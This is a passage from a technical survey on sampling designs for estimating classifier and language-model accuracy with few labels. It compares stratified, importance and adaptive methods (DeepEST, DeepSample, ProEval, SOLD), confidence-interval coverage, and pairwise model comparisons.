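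Even this limit applies only to inputs the test can generate. A model that never fails on the generated versions of the fruit question may still fail on a differently worded one.

The learning rounds can reduce the number of tests needed to measure known kinds of failure, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones. To show that undiscovered kinds together cause fewer than 1 failure in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000 uniformly sampled tests without an unfamiliar failure, the same number as without side information.

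## Finding errors while estimating accuracy

Developers often also want to use test labels to find errors they can study, fix or use as training data. Simple random sampling finds few errors when the model is accurate. With 200 labels from the pool of 10,000, it finds about 23, and if the model were right 99% of the time, it would find about two. Some of the other designs find many more.

| How the evaluator selects 200 inputs | Errors found | Of these, confident errors | Standard error |
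| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sampling | 23 | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| Strata, proportional allocation | 23 | 2.8 | 1.87 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 42 | 1.7 | 1.61 |
| Chances proportional to √e | 50 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| Chances proportional to e | 78 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

Neyman quotas and the square-root rule both move labels towards the unsure group, which improves the estimate and finds about twice as many errors. Beyond that point, moving more labels there finds more errors but makes the estimate less precise. An evaluator can compromise with quotas of 50, 65 and 85 labels for the confident, middle and unsure groups, which would find 65 errors with a standard error of 1.79 points. This is slightly more precise than proportional allocation and finds almost three times as many errors.

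If the error probabilities are accurate, a simple formula gives the yield of selecting in proportion to e. A draw picks input i with chance e_i / (Np), so the chance that it finds an error is the average of e² divided by p. This works out as

p + (1 − p)R²,

where R² is the share of variance that the signal explains. In the example it is 0.114 + 0.886 × 0.31, or 39%. With a worthless signal the evaluator finds errors at the ordinary rate, and with a perfect one every draw is an error. The standard error is the same as for simple random sampling unless the signal is perfect, so this design uses an imperfect signal entirely to find errors. Correcting the estimate with the same predictions doesn't help either. Each prediction divided by its chance of selection is the same number, so the correction is always zero.

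The errors found by selecting in proportion to e are not typical of the model's errors. The unsure group has 53% of the errors in the pool but 81% of those found. The method finds almost no confident errors, which may be the most useful to a developer because there is no other warning of them. To judge which kinds of error are common, the developer has to apply the weights to the errors found as well.

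### DeepEST

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method designed to find many errors and still give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The method is adapted from a technique for surveying rare populations, in which people already sampled lead the interviewer to others.

1. Flag every input whose signal passes a threshold, such as confidence below 70%.
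2. Draw the first input at random and label it.
3. For each later draw, choose a flagged input with probability 0.8, and otherwise choose at random from everything still unlabelled.
4. Record q, the input's overall chance of being picked at that draw by either route.
5. After each draw, calculate (errors found earlier + z/q) / N. The final estimate of the error rate is the average of these values.

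LURE also starts from the value in step 5, but DeepEST takes a plain average of these values instead of LURE's weighted average.

The random draws in step 3 work like a defensive mixture that gives the uniform distribution a weight of one fifth, so an unflagged error counts about five times as much as in a simple random sample. With 200 labels, each unflagged error adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

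Guerriero and colleagues describe the search as adaptive, meaning that inputs already selected guide the choice of later ones. Their formula gives each candidate a weight for every input already in the sample, but the weights depend only on the signals. Whether a sampled input turned out to be an error has no effect, and neither does its similarity to the candidate. When the weights are added up, the sampled inputs cancel out, so every flagged input has the same chance of being picked by this route. (In the version that *DeepSample* describes, the chance is proportional to the signal.)

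The results therefore depend heavily on the threshold. If the threshold flags only the unsure group in the example, DeepEST finds about 100 errors, but the standard error is about 3.6 points. If it also flags the middle group, DeepEST finds about 58 errors, and the standard error is about 2.1 points.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DeepEST on five image classifiers, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The table shows results for two signals, confidence alone and confidence combined with distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA). Relative efficiency compares DeepEST with simple random sampling.

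| Data and accuracy | Errors, random | Errors, confidence | Errors, combined | Efficiency, confidence | Efficiency, combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Digits, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

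The paper's headline result, that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as earlier methods with the same number of tests, is too generous as a general claim. Compared with cross-entropy-based sampling, the confidence version found 20 and 32 times as many errors on the digits, but only 6.5, 3.1 and 2.4 times as many on the photographs. The ratio has to fall as models get worse. If random sampling already finds 57 errors in 200 tests, no method can find four times as many.

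The confidence version was also less precise than simple random sampling on all five classifiers. The combined signal found fewer errors but was much more precise on the digits. However, 30 repetitions may be too few to include the rare unflagged error that would add 2.5 points.

In the doctoral thesis *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, Guerriero (2022) repeated the comparison on nine newly trained networks. DeepEST found up to eight times as many errors as the other methods. Simple random sampling gave the most precise estimates on four networks, DeepEST with the combined signal on another four, and DeepEST with likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) on one.

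The thesis also tested three networks trained with the labels of two digits swapped, which made them confidently wrong about both digits. When DeepEST used confidence as its signal, it found less than twice as many errors as simple random sampling, and its mean squared error was 3.7, 5.1 and 9.2 times that of simple random sampling for the three networks. Unlike a moderate loss of precision on a well-trained model, this is a serious drawback, because a mismatch between the model and its new data is one of the main reasons to test again.

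It is less clear how much the extra errors help when developers retrain the model. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, simulated a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 86% to 70% when two digits changed places. Accuracy reached 89% after three rounds of retraining, each following the labelling of 500 examples chosen by DeepEST. In a very similar simulation in the thesis, which used simple random sampling, accuracy recovered from 70% to 88% after four rounds. The simulations differ in other ways, so they aren't a proper comparison, but they give little reason to think a sample rich in errors is much better for retraining.

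### Eight techniques compared

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues compared DeepEST with seven other techniques. They used nine image classifiers (three for each of three datasets, with accuracies from 57% to 95%) and two models that predict steering angles. The signals were confidence, DSA and LSA for the classifiers, and LSA and the reconstruction errors of two autoencoders for the steering models. They tested budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels and repeated each setting 30 times, for 33,000 runs in total.

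The table shows the average number of errors found with 200 labels and confidence as the signal. The first two techniques don't use a signal.

| Technique | How it selects inputs | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random | Equal chances | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy-based | Makes the sample resemble the pool | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient-based | Picks the stratum that would reduce the variance most, one label at a time | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
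| Stratified | Fixes a quota for each of ten strata | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probability | In proportion to the signal | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Random groups | In proportion to the signal within random groups, without repeats | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| Two-stage | Picks a stratum in proportion to its total signal, then a random input in it | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | Mostly flagged inputs | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

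The differences in precision were much smaller. DeepEST and two-stage sampling were often significantly worse than the rest, but most of the other techniques, including simple random sampling, were statistically indistinguishable. Low-accuracy models were a partial exception, since on CIFAR-100 with confidence as the signal, simple random, stratified and gradient-based sampling did significantly better than the others. Guerriero and colleagues also ranked the techniques separately by task, budget, model accuracy and signal. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise in 22 of 24 rankings, and simple random sampling in 12.

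Two techniques that tie in this study may not be equally good. With 30 repetitions, the ratio of two mean squared errors can be as high as two by chance alone, so the study could easily miss the gain of 1.45 that proportional allocation brings in the example.

The earlier calculations predict most of this pattern. Selecting test cases in proportion to a calibrated signal finds more errors without changing the precision of the accuracy estimate, while stratification makes the estimate more precise.

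The stratified technique differs from true Neyman allocation because Guerriero and colleagues set each quota by the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the *signal* inside it, instead of the standard deviation of the errors. These can be very different. Suppose the predicted error probabilities in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 4% in the confident group, from 4% to 36% in the middle group and from 36% to 84% in the unsure group. The average prediction in each group matches its actual error rate, but the quotas would be 40, 91 and 69 instead of the 86, 71 and 43 under Neyman allocation. The evaluator would find 60 errors instead of 42, and the standard error would be 1.86 points, practically the same as with proportional quotas. This probably explains why the stratified technique found more than twice as many errors as random sampling on the digits.

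### Outliers from confident errors

Two-stage sampling usually gave reasonable estimates but was occasionally far off. On a digit classifier, Guerriero and colleagues found that its median squared error was in line with that of the other techniques, but its mean squared error was by far the worst. The outliers appeared when the model was wrong about a high-confidence input, which had a large weight. More labels did not reliably fix this. With confidence as the signal, the error for two of the three digit classifiers was no lower with 800 labels than with 50.

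Unequal-probability sampling and random groups seemed more stable, but this may be partly luck. In two-stage sampling, an input with 99.99% confidence has the average chance of selection for its stratum. When its chance depends on its own confidence instead, it is much less likely to be selected, and its weight is even larger if it is selected. Thirty repetitions may never include a misclassified input like this.

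### Which signal to use

Confidence was the best signal for finding errors in classifiers. It found the most errors in 243 of the 270 combinations of model, technique and budget. For precision, DSA was best in 112 combinations, LSA in 85 and confidence in 73. If the three were equally good, each would be best in about 90.

DSA may have done better on precision because it changed the sample less. With unequal-probability sampling on the digits, it found only 25 errors, compared with 70 for confidence and 15 for simple random sampling. A signal that barely changes the chances of selection can't produce very large weights. DeepEST found 73 errors with the same signal, presumably because its threshold picks out the most unusual inputs and ignores smaller differences.

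For the steering models, LSA gave the lowest estimation error in 35 of 60 combinations and found the most bad predictions in 52. On one model, unequal-probability sampling with LSA found 32 predictions that were wrong by at least 12.5 degrees, while simple random sampling found 10. The same sampling method found 11 or 12 when it used the autoencoder signals.

### Language models

The ranking of the techniques was different for a language model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) applied all the DeepSample techniques except cross-entropy-based sampling to DistilBERT, a small model from 2019. The model's task was to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative, and its accuracy was 89% to 92% on the three datasets used. The signals were confidence and predictive entropy. With only two classes,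 these put the inputs in exactly the same order, so any difference between their results comes from how the scores are spaced.

With 200 labels and confidence as the signal, stratified sampling found 70 to 79 errors, compared with 17 to 22 for simple random sampling. But it gave the worst accuracy estimates, although it had been the most consistent technique in DeepSample. Gradient-based and simple random sampling gave some of the best estimates.

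Setting quotas by the spread of the signal is a likely cause. A model fine-tuned for a two-class task can be almost 100% confident about most inputs, so the signal hardly varies in the strata that hold most of the pool. Those strata then get very few labels. In the example, if the predicted error probabilities in the confident group ranged only from 0 to 0.2%, the group would get two or three of the 200 labels, and the standard error would be about 6 points. Quotas based on a cautious estimate of each stratum's error rate would avoid this.

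Some of the other results look like software or counting problems. When the random-groups technique used confidence, it found fewer errors than simple random sampling on all three datasets, as it would if it favoured high-confidence inputs over low-confidence ones. On the smallest dataset, unequal-probability sampling with 800 labels found 350 errors on average, although the model makes only 141 errors on the whole dataset. The technique draws with replacement, so the count must include repeats. Even the 85 errors it found there with 200 labels can include at most about 64 different errors.

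The reversal on film reviews fits the variation between tasks and models that Asgari and colleagues later found for code models.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses different rules to select questions for estimating accuracy and for finding errors. Its surrogate, a Gaussian process, predicts how likely the target is to fail each question and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. To estimate accuracy, *ProEval* picks the question that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average. To find errors, it keeps only the questions that the target is likely to fail and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction, so that the search doesn't stay among questions whose results the surrogate can already predict confidently.

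In 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error-finding rule found 48 failures on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, compared with 17 for random selection. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, it found 30, compared with 7. The rule's failures were more alike than those found at random, scoring about 0.7 against 1.0 on a measure of how much the questions differ in meaning. A developer may therefore learn less from 48 of them than from 48 more varied failures.

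Both rules always pick the highest-scoring question, so the other questions have no chance of selection and the evaluator can't weight the results. ProEval estimates accuracy by averaging the surrogate's predictions. With earlier models' results as side information, its estimates often came within one percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Flash's true error rate after one or two tests. The method depends on choosing earlier models that resemble the target, and choosing them badly made the estimation error up to 100 times as large.

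Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions modelled on likely failures. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of these guided questions in the style of StrategyQA and 5.1% of those written without this guidance. When people checked 80 generated questions, Gemini 3 Pro's answer was wrong for eight. The target model had given the same wrong answer to five of those, so automatic grading would have missed these failures. The failure rate on generated questions doesn't directly measure accuracy on the pool, because those questions aren't in it.

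If the labels already exist and the main limit is how many cases the model can be run on, an evaluator can include every case of the rare class. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for language models that look for illicit payments in a network of transactions. Its reduced test set contains all the illicit payments and a sample of the legitimate ones. Users apply Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate precision and F1 on the full test set, and study the unweighted errors to see what went wrong.

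Such a sample can also make a model look more useful than it is. In one experiment, a conventional classifier handled most payments, and a language model rechecked some that the classifier had labelled legitimate. The rechecked payments came from a group containing all the illicit payments and the legitimate ones hardest to tell apart from them. The F1 score rose from 68.1% to 87.3%, but labelling all the rechecked payments illicit, without a language model, also gave 87.3%. The gain came almost entirely from the choice of payments, which relied on the correct labels and would be impossible in real use.

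## Confidence intervals and comparisons between models

An evaluator who reports an error rate of 11.5% also has to say how far off it might be, usually with a 95% *confidence interval*, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval's *coverage*, the share of all possible samples whose interval contains the true value, should be 95%. The earlier examples calculated standard errors from the true error rates, which a real evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the same labels as the error rate, and if that estimate is often too small, coverage falls below 95%.

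### Standard errors from one sample

For a stratified sample, the evaluator estimates the variance inside each stratum from its own labels:

v = Σ W_g² (1 − n_g/N_g) p̂_g(1 − p̂_g) / (n_g − 1).

The estimated standard error is √v. In the earlier sample with proportional allocation, the evaluator found 3 errors among 140 confident inputs, 9 among 40 middle ones and 11 among 20 unsure ones. The formula gives 1.94 points, so the interval for the error rate runs from 7.7% to 15.3%. The formula for a simple random sample would give 2.24 points and an unnecessarily wide interval.

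The formula requires at least two labels in every stratum, but two are still very few. If a stratum's error rate is 20%, the model gets both labeled cases right or both wrong 68% of the time, and the stratum then adds nothing to v. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested one design with 100 labels in which 30 of the 40 strata had only two. Merging small strata before sampling avoids having so few labels in a stratum.

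With unequal chances of selection, each draw gives its own estimate of the error rate, y = z/(Nq), and the final estimate is the average of these. If the draws are independent, the variance estimate is

v = Σ (y − p̂)² / (n(n − 1)).

If the evaluator also corrects the estimate with predictions fixed in advance, y becomes ē + (z − e)/(Nq) and the formula stays the same.

### Why intervals can be too narrow

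These variance estimates are correct on average, but they can be far too small in most samples. In the earlier example of a wrong belief about the confident group, the true standard error under the square-root rule was 3.60 points. The estimated standard error was about 0.98 points in the 85% of samples that contained no errors from the confident group, and about 8.7 in most of the others. A nominal 95% interval contained the true error rate in only about 74% of samples. Nearly all the intervals that missed it were too low, which made the model look better than it was.

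A good design can have a milder version of this problem. Under Neyman allocation, the 86 labels from the confident group contain no errors in 18% of samples. The formula then treats the error rate for that group, which makes up 70% of the pool, as zero. Adding half an error and half a correct answer to the group's counts raises its contribution to the standard error from zero to about half the true value.

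Resampling the data doesn't help with confident errors that the evaluator never drew, because every resample comes from the original sample. Berrada and colleagues measure the precision of active testing with a *bootstrap*. They draw from the sample's weighted losses at random with replacement, average the draws, and repeat this 1,000 times. The variance of the averages is their estimate of the mean squared error, and it is practically the same as v.

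Berrada and colleagues put a 95% interval around the estimated mean squared error of their method's loss estimate. The interval contained the actual mean squared error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most experiments with at least 100 labels. These figures show how well the method estimates its own precision, not how often an interval for the model's loss would contain the true loss.

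### Coverage after a pilot

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured coverage for their 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels per system. In each design in the table, the evaluator pools the pilot labels with the later ones and uses the ordinary stratified formula.

| How the evaluator sets the quotas after the pilot | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- |
| From the automatic scores | 93.75% to 95.08% |
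| Half from the pilot, half proportional | 92.17% to 94.02% |
| Half from the pilot, half from the scores | 88.09% to 93.54% |
| From the pilot | 75.24% to 91.22% |

Averaging the pilot-based and score-based quotas gave more accurate estimates than using the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its confidence intervals were less reliable.

To find the cause, Liu, Zou and colleagues recalculated the intervals using the true variance, computed from the complete set of labels. They first did this for the unbiased composite estimate. Coverage rose from 85–93% to 94–95%, so the original intervals had been too narrow. The mean of the estimated variance was within 1% of the true variance, but its median was only 55% to 75% of it. A likely reason is that a stratum whose pilot labels happen to agree gets few further labels, and if those agree too, the stratum adds nothing to the estimated variance.

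Pooling also biases the estimate. Even when Liu, Zou and colleagues used the true variance, the pooled intervals for pilot-based quotas had coverage as low as 87% for some systems. Coverage reached 95% for all systems only after they also subtracted the bias.

A bias as large as the standard error lowers the coverage of a 95% confidence interval to 83%. If the bias doesn't shrink, more labels make coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. This problem may not show in the root mean squared error. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) tested a text classifier with a true accuracy of 69.5%. The root mean squared error of active testing stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 points from 10 to 100 labels, although its average estimate was clearly too high from about 60 labels on.

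### Intervals when the chances keep changing

Confidence intervals usually rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. If the evaluator changes the selection probabilities after every label, the draws are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues therefore use a version of the theorem for *martingales* in *Pro-Active Inference*. A martingale behaves like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game, where the gambler can choose each stake after seeing all the earlier results, but the expected gain from the next bet is still zero.

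At draw t, their method calculates

φ_t = b_t + c_t, with c_t = (z_t − e_t) / (N q_t).

Here b_t is the evaluator's current guess at the error rate. It is the sum of the errors found so far and the predicted error probabilities of all the unlabelled inputs, divided by N. Given the earlier labels, φ_t has expected value p, so φ_t − p is like the winnings from one round of a fair game. The final estimate is the unweighted average of the φ_t.

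With enough labels, this estimate is approximately normal if three conditions hold. Every unlabelled input must have at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. The variance per draw must converge, and no single draw may contribute much of the total variance.

The standard error is σ̂/√n, where

σ̂² = (1/n) [ Σ c_t² − Σ (p̂_{t−1} − b_t)² ]

and p̂_{t−1} is the average of the earlier φ values. The second sum starts at the second draw. This is the usual formula for a variance, the average square minus the square of the average, with p̂_{t−1} in place of the unknown error rate. The early values of p̂_{t−1} are noisy, which tends to make the subtracted term too large and the interval too narrow. Wu and colleagues therefore add a small positive correction that fades as labels accumulate. For an interval that applies to future inputs, they also add p̂(1 −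 p̂)/N to the squared standard error.

Coverage was close to 95% on seven of their eight datasets. The exception was a set of 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,600 labels, coverage was 64.6%, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The initial prediction model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that most samples missed these cases, which would make both the estimate and its standard error too low, as in the example with the wrong belief.

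The theorem is an approximation for large samples. Some inequalities hold at every sample size, but they can be too weak to use. In their earlier paper on testing with benchmark questions, Wu and colleagues give an example with 1,200 labels and a uniform share of 5%. That share caps the weights at 20, so a single draw could in principle give a value about 20 away from the true accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality takes into account only this largest possible deviation, and its 95% interval has a half-width of

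20 × √(2 log 40 / 1,200) = 1.57.

An interval that wide contains every possible accuracy. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 1.2 million draws.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model B is a possible replacement for A, the target model in the example. On each input, let d be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The difference in accuracy is the average of d over the pool. If the two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the evaluator knows d is 0 without a label and can use all the labels on inputs where the models disagree.

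Suppose models A and B disagree on 800 of the 10,000 inputs. A alone is right on 360 of these (45%), B alone on 280 (35%), and neither on 160 (20%). A is therefore right on 80 more inputs than B, so its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher.

A simple random sample of 200 from the whole pool contains only 16 disagreements on average. The variance of d over the pool is 0.064 − 0.008², so the standard error of the difference is

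√(0.0639 / 200) = 1.79 points.

If the evaluator draws all 200 from the disagreements, the average of d there is 0.10 and its variance is 0.80 − 0.10² = 0.79. The evaluator multiplies the sample average by 0.08, the disagreements' share of the pool, so the standard error is

0.08 × √(0.79 / 200) = 0.50 points.

That is as precise as about 2,500 labels drawn from the whole pool. The sample now includes a quarter of the disagreements, so the finite-pool correction reduces the standard error to 0.44 points. Testing each model on its own random sample of 200 would use 400 labels and still have a standard error of 3.2 points.

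Even a standard error of 0.44 points is large compared with a true difference of 0.8 points, so the 95% interval would exclude zero in slightly under half of samples. Labelling the other 600 cases where the models disagree would give the exact difference on the pool, which would otherwise take thousands of labels.

The method gives only the difference in accuracy between the two models, so an evaluator who wants either model's accuracy also has to label some of the inputs on which the models agree. It also requires a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for multiple-choice questions. With free text, a program that wrongly treats two answers as equivalent removes that input from the comparison, which can bias the result.

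### Reusing a sample for another model

An evaluator can reuse a labelled sample chosen for A to test other models. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but it may be much less precise. Suppose model C also has an error rate of 11.4% but errs equally often in all three of A's confidence groups. The table gives the standard errors with 200 labels.

| Design chosen for A | Standard error for A | Standard error for C |
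| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sampling | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Strata, proportional allocation | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 1.61 | 2.56 |
| Chances proportional to √e | 1.70 | 2.78 |

Proportional allocation does not worsen the estimate of C's accuracy, while the unequal designs waste labels on inputs that are not especially hard for C. A newer model may well differ from A in this way if it correctly handles many of the inputs that A was unsure about and got wrong. A sample meant for several models should therefore give inputs fairly even chances of selection, or base those chances on difficulty for a range of models.

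### Rankings

More accurate estimates for most systems don't guarantee a better ranking. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

Var(θ̂_j − θ̂_k) = Var(θ̂_j) + Var(θ̂_k) − 2 Cov(θ̂_j, θ̂_k).

If two systems answer the same questions, an unusually hard sample lowers both accuracy estimates, and part of the error cancels in the difference between them. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this on the 19 systems, using ten strata per system and proportional quotas. With 250 labels per system, the estimates ranked 7.8% of pairs wrongly when each system had its own random order of questions, and 6.7% when all systems shared one random order.

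They then compared several ways of setting the quotas, all with a shared order of questions.

| Quotas | Pairs in the wrong order | Best system identified | Top three found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| From the automatic scores | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
| A fifth proportional, the rest from the scores | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| A fifth proportional, the rest half from the pilot and half from the scores | 5.99% | 99.40% | 95.86% |

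Quotas based only on the scores reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they were worse for ranking on all three measures. With 100 labels per system, they led to the wrong winner in 14.2% of simulations, compared with 10.1% for proportional quotas. The best system was one of the six whose estimates became less accurate, with a mean squared error 51% higher than under proportional quotas. An evaluator choosing a winner mainly needs precise estimates for the leading systems.

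### Labelling for a release decision

A developer who updates a model may only need to know whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within some tolerance δ. The share of inputs on which the old and new versions disagree sometimes answers this question without any labels. If they disagree on 8% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most eight percentage points.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method that labels one input at a time and stops when the evidence is conclusive. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable with this kind of stopping. A developer who recalculates a 95% interval after every label, and stops the first time it supports a decision, has many chances to be misled and will be wrong too often.

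SOLD uses a series of bets instead. To test whether accuracy has improved by more than δ, the developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each draw by

1 + λ(Z − δ),

where Z is the estimate of the change from that draw alone, corrected with the predictions of an automatic judge. The developer sets the stake λ before the draw. If the true change is δ or less, the bets don't gain on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. SOLD runs four such tests on the same draws, for changes above and below each end of the tolerance range. It requires a wealth of 40 to reject a hypothesis, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision to 5% whenever the developer stops.

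The wealth must never become negative, which affects the choice of inputs to label. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right about some input. Neyman allocation would rarely select that input, so the input would have a large weight if selected. If only the old version turned out to be right, Z would be far below zero. The developer has to keep every stake small enough that this result would not make the wealth negative, even if it never happens, so the evidence builds up slowly. SOLD avoids this by giving each input a chance of selection at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

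In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. In one setting, the number of labels it needed increased from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Uniform selection, with the judge used only to correct the estimate, needed 16% more labels than SOLD. For updates of real language models on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Neyman allocation needed 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD, uniform selection needed 36% more, and no method made a wrong decision.

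Skipping inputs on which the two versions agreed saved many labels. When the versions agreed on 85% of the simulated inputs, SOLD decided after 23 to 159 labels on average, depending on the judge and the size of the change. When every input could be a disagreement, it needed 128 to 1,535. With a severely overconfident judge, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels as a variant that recalibrated the judge's probabilities as labels arrived.
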